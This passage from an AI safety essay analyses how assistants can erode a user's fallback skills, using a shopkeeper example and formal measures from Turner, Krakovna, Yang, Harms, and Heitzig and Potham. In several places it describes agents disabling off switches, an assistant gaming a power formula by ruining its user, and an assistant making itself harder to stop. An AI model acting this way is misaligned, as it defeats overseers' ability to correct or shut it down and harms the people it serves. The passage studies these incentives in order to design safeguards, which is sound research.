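where R is how easily the agent can reach state s from the baseline or from the present, and the sum covers all n states. It counts only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation also counts gains. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that escapes shutdown becomes able to achieve more, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues found the same in a simulation with an off switch. Using the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, and agents penalized for any change left it working.

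Neither measure would protect Mara as it stands, because both concern what the agent can do. Her assistant can still reach all 64 outcomes after she has forgotten everything, so relative reachability gives a penalty of zero. If it were applied to what she could reach without the assistant, the penalty for her fall from 16 outcomes to 1 would be 15/64, or about 0.23.

Counting gains as well as losses in Mara's fallback power would then be a mistake, because it would penalize the assistant for teaching her. Counting gains makes more sense for the assistant's own abilities, where attainable utility preservation would discourage the upgrade from 64 outcomes to 256. So a designer might reasonably penalize losses in Mara's fallback power and gains in the assistant's power.

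### How slow losses escape a stepwise baseline

A stepwise baseline works best when an action has its effect immediately. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, so there is little to penalize. By the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent has two steps to disable its off switch. If it does so at the first step, the penalty is only 1, because it could have waited and disabled the switch at the second. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with their default discount factor of 0.996. The version of their method that compared only single steps failed this test.

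Both groups therefore simulate the future in which the agent acts now and then does nothing, and compare it with the future in which the agent does nothing from the start. With these simulations, called inaction rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for breaking the vase when it puts the vase on the belt.

Mara's skill is harder to protect. If the number of outcomes she can reach without the assistant falls from 4 to 1 over 36 months, she loses about 0.06 bits a month. The monthly penalties would add up to the full 2 bits, so a stepwise method can account for a slow loss, but it fails to do so in three circumstances.

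The first is a tolerance that resets each month. If Mara loses 2 per cent of her outcomes, she loses about 0.03 bits, so under a monthly 98 per cent rule she could lose 2 bits in less than six years without the assistant ever breaking the rule.

The comparison also fails to show a loss if Mara wouldn't have practised during a month without the assistant. Some of the software engineers mentioned earlier put off work until their AI was available again. If Mara did the same, her skill would fade whether or not the assistant worked that month, so the comparison would show no difference. Her skill would fade because she expects the assistant to return, and a one-month absence wouldn't change that expectation.

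Finally, doing nothing can become dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so there is no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Once the assistant runs Mara's payroll, a sudden idle month could leave her staff unpaid and close the shop. Almost anything the assistant does will compare well with that, and even better as she grows more dependent. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road. For the assistant, this might be an orderly handover to Mara or a bookkeeper, but someone would have to define it for each kind of work.

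### Comparison with another assistant

Yang and colleagues measure a bystander's disempowerment against a reference assistant rather than against inaction. They add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode, giving later steps less weight. The trained and reference assistants start from the same situation, and each produces its own sequence of events. Damage by the trained assistant therefore can't lower the baseline, whereas it does when the baseline is fallback power computed from the present state.

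They also prove a condition under which the bystander must be disempowered. Suppose some actions help the user but reduce the bystander's discounted future empowerment by at least δ bits compared with the reference. Let η be the number of extra times the trained assistant takes such actions, with later ones weighted less. If everything else it does raises the bystander's empowerment by at most ε bits, the bystander loses overall whenever ηδ > ε. For example, ten extra actions, counted after this weighting, that each remove 0.3 bits outweigh a gain of 2 bits elsewhere. The result depends on how often the assistant takes such actions, so their availability alone isn't enough.

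In the experiments, the share of layouts in which the bystander lost power varied with the assistant's abilities and objective. Each row covers 100 random layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Maximized the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
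| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a significant difference only in the last two rows, where the assistants were most capable. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box is less likely to obstruct the bystander by accident because it has more ways to help the user. One assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.

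The random reference is a reasonable stand-in for no help in these experiments, where the actions are small moves of boxes. It would be a poor one for Mara, because an assistant that took over her shop and picked results at random would leave her with 0 bits, and almost any real assistant would score higher. If the reference were last year's model, which delivered 48 outcomes, she would have about 5.6 bits. The present assistant would compare well with that model even if she had lost all her skills by relying on both.

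To detect deskilling, one would have to let each assistant work for three years, remove both, and compare what Mara could do afterwards. The simulations can't show deskilling because the people in them never learn or forget, and the researchers computed empowerment only three steps ahead. But the definition could cover it, and a suitable reference might be an assistant that does the same work while keeping her in practice.

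### Harms's measure of a principal's power

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, proposed a measure that also covers attempts to change what people want. It concerns a principal, the person an AI serves, and asks how far results depend on the principal's actions. A set of values v is a rule that scores outcomes. The measure draws two sets of values, v and v′, from a fixed distribution, and assumes that the principal really holds v′. Power is then

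(average score by v if the principal acts on v) − (average score by v if the principal acts on v′).

The assumption about v′ prevents an AI from earning credit by bypassing the principal's actions. Harms illustrates this with a queen who scores pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. If her servants bring what she ordered 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise one of the other two foods, her power is about 31. If they always bring what she ordered, her power is about 57. If they read her face and always bring her favourite, whatever she orders, her power is zero, just as Mara has no empowerment when the assistant guesses her wishes.

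Harms then defined the AI's contribution as the principal's power under the AI's policy minus the principal's power if the AI did nothing. Because the measure uses a fixed distribution of values, it doesn't discourage the AI from brainwashing people. He therefore multiplied the contribution by a second factor, which falls as the principal's values move away from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing.

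This second baseline discourages the AI from discussing the history of philosophy with someone, since that might change their mind. It also stops the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others, because they would have been manipulated if it had done nothing. Harms suggested a much shorter absence. We can imagine that the AI has a tiny chance, such as 1 in 10^30, of freezing for any given minute, and use the values the person would have if it froze now.

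Freezing Mara's assistant for a minute would change neither her values nor what she can order by the end of the month, so the baseline gives her 6 bits at every stage. If she has gradually stopped caring about running the shop herself, the values used in the measurement already include that change. The short freeze can detect whether the assistant is talking her into something this minute, but not whether it has changed her values over three years.

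About a year later, Harms found a more serious fault in the power formula. Suppose Mara wants exactly one of her 64 outcomes, and each is equally likely to be the one she wants. She scores that outcome at 100, the others at 0 and bankruptcy at −100. The assistant can tell what she wants from evidence other than her order, so it could obey when the order doesn't match her wish and bankrupt the shop when it does. In the formula's first term, order and wish rarely match, so the assistant nearly always obeys. In the second term they always match, so the assistant bankrupts the shop, and the formula subtracts the resulting −100, which raises the score. Mara's real orders usually match her wishes, so this assistant would usually bankrupt her shop.

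| What the formula subtracts | Score for obeying | Score for ruining her when order and wish match |
|---|---|---|
| The whole second term | 98 | 197 |
| Half of the second term | 99 | 147 |
| Nothing | 100 | 97 |

The fault has the same source as the trap in the reliance gap. If a formula subtracts a quantity that falls as the person's situation gets worse, an assistant can score well by making that situation worse.

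Harms's simplest repair was to drop the second term, which makes obedience the better policy here. But he worried that when the principal's orders are unclear, the AI would then pursue whatever is useful under most possible values, such as acquiring power, until someone clarified the orders. He concluded that it was best to keep the formula only as a warning.

A reader suggested two changes. The first was to halve the second term, which the reader expected to prevent ruin but not the accumulation of resources. In Mara's case, halving doesn't prevent ruin, because two random draws from 64 wishes rarely match. They would have to match at least a third of the time for it to work. The second was to subtract either the second term or the result when the principal does nothing, whichever is higher. Obeying then scores 98 and ruin 97, provided the assistant leaves the shop alone when Mara gives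 no orders. If it bankrupts the shop even without orders, ruin scores 197 again.

The same reader suggested a more promising measure of reliance, in which a weak AI model also gets the assistant's advice and is told to finish the task. If the weak model can reach 60 of the 64 outcomes with this advice, Mara's own ability accounts for only about 0.09 bits of her total power. An assistant rewarded for the difference between her power and the model's would have to give help that draws on what she can do. It might also leave out steps that the model needs and she doesn't, but nobody has tested how such an assistant would behave.

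### Floors on fallback power

Designers can avoid subtraction by requiring that Mara's fallback power never drop below a set floor. If the floor is fixed at 4 bits before she first uses the assistant, later losses can't lower it. Before redirecting the bookkeeper's salary to computing power, the assistant must make sure that she could still bring about 16 outcomes without the assistant's help, for example by teaching her his work. A floor is less rigid than a rule that the shop must stay as it was, because if the bookkeeper chooses to retire, the assistant can find her another one instead of stopping him.

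But an assistant that only has to respect the floor has no reason to keep Mara above it. If she had built up 20 outcomes by the time someone introduced a floor of 4 bits, or 16 outcomes, the assistant could let her lose four.

A fixed floor also misses never-skilling, which several of the trials described earlier found. Without the assistant, Mara would have gone from 16 outcomes to 20, but she meets the floor if she stays at 16. The floor protects beginners least, because they have the most to learn. An apprentice who starts with one outcome has 0 bits, so the floor is 0 bits and every assistant always meets it. If the apprentice would have learned to bring about 16 outcomes in three years but learns nothing with the assistant, the loss is 4 bits, and the floor doesn't count it.

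The obvious remedy is to raise the floor over time to match what the person would have learned without the assistant. The apprentice's floor could rise from 0 to 4 bits over three years, based on how earlier apprentices progressed. But people learn at different rates, so if most apprentices end up able to reach between 8 and 32 outcomes, the right floor for any one of them could be from 3 to 5 bits. Someone other than the assistant should estimate the floor, because the assistant benefits from a low estimate.

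The estimate would also become less reliable over time. As more apprentices use assistants, there are fewer people from whom to estimate what an apprentice learns without one. If designers kept updating the floor to match what apprentices typically know, it would fall along with everyone's skills, just as fallback power computed from the present state falls as Mara's skills do. Records from before assistants became common would avoid this, but the trade may have changed since then. A practical compromise is to use a fixed floor for skills a person already has and a rising one for people in training, who have usually said what they intend to learn.

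Another weakness of any floor in bits is that it doesn't protect particular goals. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment doesn't depend on which states an agent can reach. If an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, empowerment might stay the same. Mara could likewise still have 4 bits if she lost the ability to pay her staff and file her taxes without the assistant but gained the ability to arrange her shop window in 16 ways.

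Listing the goals solves this. Non-obstruction already considers each goal separately, and a stricter version would require that Mara can attain every goal on the list after the assistant has gone. But a long list would preserve skills nobody needs, such as filling in a paper form that the tax office no longer accepts. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from people's feedback. Mara might choose just a few goals, such as paying wages, filing taxes and moving her records to another supplier.

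## Making the assistant plan for its own absence

A floor on fallback power limits what the assistant may do without changing its objective. Heitzig and Potham suggest changing what the assistant expects instead. If it plans as though it might stop working, Mara's power without it becomes part of the future it is trying to improve. They sketch two versions in a short appendix, without a proof or a simulation.

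### An assistant that expects to fail

The assistant chooses its actions using a world model, which predicts each action's consequences. Heitzig and Potham wrap this model in another that adds, at each step, a probability δ that the assistant becomes defunct, temporarily or permanently. While defunct, it does nothing. The objective stays the same.

They ask for a δ above 1 − γ, where γ is the assistant's discount factor, but don't explain this threshold. A likely reason is the amount of time the assistant then expects to miss. If the failure is permanent, the share of its discounted future that comes after the failure is

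f = γδ / (1 − γ + γδ).

With γ = 0.99 per month and δ = 0.01, f is just under one half, so at the threshold the assistant gives Mara's months without it about as much weight as her months with it.

Suppose the bookkeeper has gone, so Mara has 6 bits with the assistant and 2 without it. The assistant has time for one project. It can upgrade itself so that she can reach 256 outcomes with its help, which gives her 8 bits while the assistant works and 2 if it fails. Or it can teach her four more jobs, which keeps her at 6 bits while the assistant works and gives her 3 if it fails.

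An assistant that maximized her average number of bits would compare 8 − 6f with 6 − 3f, and would teach her only if f were above two thirds. Heitzig and Potham's risk-averse measure averages the penalty 2^(−I) instead. Teaching then wins if

(1 − f)/64 + f/8 < (1 − f)/256 + f/4,

which means f > 3/35, or about 8.6 per cent. The threshold is so much lower because each lost bit doubles the penalty. Having 2 bits instead of 3 after a failure adds 1/8 to the penalty, while having 6 bits instead of 8 before it adds only 3/256.

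In the table, the risk-averse figures are average penalties converted back into bits.

| f | Upgrade, average bits | Teach, average bits | Upgrade, risk-averse | Teach, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.94 | 5.97 | 7.30 | 5.90 |
| 5% | 7.70 | 5.85 | 5.95 | 5.57 |
| 20% | 6.80 | 5.40 | 4.23 | 4.74 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 4.50 | 2.98 | 3.83 |
| 70% | 3.80 | 3.90 | 2.50 | 3.44 |

An f of 8.6 per cent corresponds to a failure rate of about 1 in 1,060 per month, roughly a tenth of the minimum that Heitzig and Potham ask for. An assistant that averaged bits would still choose the upgrade at the minimum rate, so the safeguard depends on both the risk-averse measure and the rate.

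Under the same assumption, an assistant using the risk-averse measure would have kept the bookkeeper instead of spending his salary on computing power if f was above 4 per cent.

### An assistant that expects to turn against people

The second safeguard deals with a corrupted assistant, which might use everything it controls against Mara, whereas a failed one does nothing. Heitzig and Potham add a flag to the world model that marks the assistant as corrupted, and a small probability at each step that the flag switches on permanently. While it is on, the sign of human power is reversed, so the planning rule that made the assistant raise Mara's power now makes it lower her power. When the healthy assistant evaluates a future in which it has been corrupted, it reverses the sign of the corrupted assistant's score, because a high score there is bad for Mara.

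Suppose the assistant could take sole control of the shop's bank account, which would raise Mara's total from 6 bits to 7. If it merely failed, the bank would restore her access and she would have 3 bits, the same as if she had kept control. The first safeguard therefore gives it no reason to refuse the account. But a corrupted assistant with the account could leave her with 0 bits, and without the account it could only reduce her to 3. If c is the chance of corruption, taking the account pays only when

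(1 − c)/128 + c < (1 − c)/64 + c/8,

which means c < 1/113, or about 0.9 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to anything a corrupted successor would inherit, such as money, passwords, computing power or new abilities. It also gives the assistant a reason to leave its pause and destroy buttons working, since Mara could use them against the successor.

However, the published recipe has a flaw that almost cancels this effect. The long-run score L adds up penalties over all future steps before converting them into bits, so a longer future lowers it. With γ = 0.99, the discounted number of steps is 100, which lowers L by log2 100, or about 6.6 bits. If Mara has 6 bits forever, L is about −0.6. If the assistant is corrupted and she still has 6 bits, its own score is −6 − 6.6 = −12.6, and reversing the sign gives +12.6. The corrupted future therefore scores 13.3 bits higher, although Mara has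 the same power in both.

Even a successor that left her with 0 bits would score +6.6, so the healthy assistant would rate that future above one in which it kept serving her. In the bank account example, if corruption could happen only at the next step, the assistant would take the account unless it thought corruption about 99 per cent likely. Designers could fix this by averaging the penalties over time, instead of summing them, before reversing any signs. The limit for c would then return to 0.9 per cent.

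In the main text of both their papers, Heitzig and Potham describe a slightly different failure, in which the assistant starts to act at random. This is worse for Mara than an assistant that does nothing, because a random assistant still running the shop would interfere with the jobs she had learned to do herself. She would need a way to lock it out as well as the skills to replace it.

### What the assumption costs

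Somebody has to choose the failure rate, and the suggested minimum is little help because it depends on how far ahead the assistant plans, not on how often such systems fail. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 would lower the minimum from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 without making the assistant more reliable. The supplier benefits from a low rate if it earns more from upgrades than from lessons. Mara might want a high rate for payroll and a low one for window displays, but a single rate covers everything.

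A high rate protects Mara against failures but leaves her with fewer outcomes when nothing fails. Suppose the true f is 1 per cent and the designers set it at 20. The assistant then teaches Mara, even though at the true rate the upgrade is worth 7.30 risk-averse bits and the lessons only 5.90. Every month that nothing fails, she has 64 outcomes instead of 256. That may be acceptable if she prefers the protection to the extra outcomes, but she should be the one to decide.

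Whether the assistant can change the rate also matters. If the world model estimates the chance of failure from the assistant's circumstances, then backup servers, a second power supply or a disabled off switch will lower it. Suppose f is 20 per cent and the assistant can reduce it to 5 per cent by securing itself. The secured upgrade is worth 5.95 bits and the lessons 4.74, so the assistant secures itself, upgrades and teaches her nothing. A safeguard meant to reduce dependence would then reward the assistant for making itself harder to stop. Fixing δ in the outer model, where no action can affect it, removes this incentive, but any failures the inner model predicts would still give the assistant an ordinary reason to protect itself.

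A fixed rate, however, requires the assistant to plan on a belief that its own records may contradict. If its true failure rate were 5 per cent a month, it would have only about a 1 in 470 chance of getting through ten years without failing. An assistant that learned from ten years without a failure would lower its estimate, so designers would have to stop it from updating this one number. If Mara then asked how likely it was to fail next year, its honest answer would differ from the figure in its plans.

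Designers can avoid the false belief by letting the assistant hold an accurate estimate of its failure rate while instructing it to still give a weight of f to the power Mara would have without it. The assistant would make the same choices, and Mara would give up the same amount of help, but f would represent how much her independence matters instead of a predicted failure rate.

### Scheduled practice in aviation

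Airlines face a similar trade-off with the autopilot, since pilots who rely on it must still be able to take over. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notes that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of their flight time, usually takeoff and landing. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially entire flights. The captain should decide when this is safe, considering weather, traffic and the crew's experience.

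This advice is not binding, and neither is the guidance that EASA, the European regulator, revised in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025). US airlines, however, must provide some manual training in simulators. The rule, in *Pilots* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires each pilot to have practised manually controlled slow flight, instrument departures and arrivals, and recovery from upsets, among other exercises, within the previous 24 months, and recovery from a bounced landing within the previous 36 months.

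There is reasonable evidence that recent practice matters. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots as they flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights a month, stayed on course less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The study did not assign pilots to long-haul or short-haul flying, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

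*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, 2014) found a different pattern. As Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It*, pilots kept their instrument scanning and manual control largely intact even if they said they rarely practised. But some of the thinking that manual flight requires had weakened, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The studies used different tests, so both results may be right. For Mara, Casner's result suggests that typing up invoices herself once a month would be poor practice if she is losing the ability to judge which supplier to pay first.

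These findings support practice in general but don't establish how much is enough. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence validates them. *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills* likewise calls for more research before regulators can base training standards on science. A direct test would be to assign similar pilots to different amounts of manual flying and compare them after a year or more.

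Permission to practise may not be enough either. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over twenty airlines, which the training specialist Sunjoo Advani presented. Respondents said many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying with passengers aboard, and pilots avoid it because monitoring software might flag their deviations. One said less experienced pilots practise less than their colleagues. The survey is small and relies partly on managers' impressions, but the incentive it describes is plausible. If an employer judged Mara by how quickly she closed the month's accounts, she would have little reason to close them by hand.

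### Proposals in medicine

Doctors have begun to propose similar habits. In *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) argue that junior doctors should form their own view of a case before they consult AI. Otherwise, they may get good at editing answers but have less practice at reasoning from scratch. The rule takes little time, applies to every case, and gives doctors a view of their own to compare with the AI's answer. Programmers could do the same by writing down the likely cause of an error before asking an assistant, which would exercise the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

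The rule is harder to follow when software gives its answer immediately, as in colonoscopy. Doctors could instead do some procedures with the software off, but those in the Polish study were already doing this when their detection rate in those procedures fell. If the software caused the fall, occasional unassisted work did not prevent it, at least without deliberate training or feedback.

Another proposal is to train doctors to supervise AI. *Deskilling dilemma* suggests that their role may shift toward checking AI's output, and that AI can also help teach them. However, *Ontological deskilling* summarizes an account in which people lose skills partly because they shift from doing a task to monitoring it. Bainbridge gave a similar warning about automated plants.

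Natali (2025) explains that trainees build expertise by working through progressively harder cases under supervision. To prevent never-skilling, a hospital could reserve some cases at each level of difficulty for trainees to work out first, and a senior doctor or an AI could check the result before it affects the patient. So far, the argument for such measures rests on what is known about practice in general, not on trials of the measures themselves.

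### Switching the assistant off on purpose

Mara could also hold fallback drills, in which she runs the shop without the assistant for a while. Suppose her fallback power would fade from 2 bits to 0 without practice, but one month a year without the assistant would keep it at 2. By the risk-averse measure, the drills are worth doing if the assistant would otherwise be absent more than about 2.5 per cent of the time. She would lose less by drilling one job at a time, such as payroll in March and taxes in June, because the assistant could keep doing the rest.

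A drill also tests the assistant's estimate of what Mara could do alone. Heitzig and Potham's safeguards rely on that estimate, which may be wrong. A month without the assistant would show whether she can open her own records, whether the bank accepts her signature and whether she remembers how to file the tax return.

Real absences would also make the assistant's assumption partly true. If Mara switched it off for one month in twelve, it would be absent 8.3 per cent of the time, just short of the 8.6 per cent at which it would rather teach her than upgrade itself. One month in eleven would be enough. But if it knew the dates, it could prepare by paying bills early and postponing difficult decisions, and she would get through the month without learning anything.

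Some drills should therefore come without warning. The FAA similarly recommends adding unexpected scenarios for pilots, because their performance in familiar, repetitive exercises may not reveal their underlying skill. An unannounced drill is riskier for a shop than for a pilot in a simulator, so Mara might keep the assistant on standby for emergencies or practise on a copy of her accounts.

The drill should also match the failure Mara is preparing for. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that preparations for recovery begin before anything has failed, and that failures may be correlated if institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. If Mara used a rival company's assistant during her month without her own, she would be practising only for the loss of one supplier.
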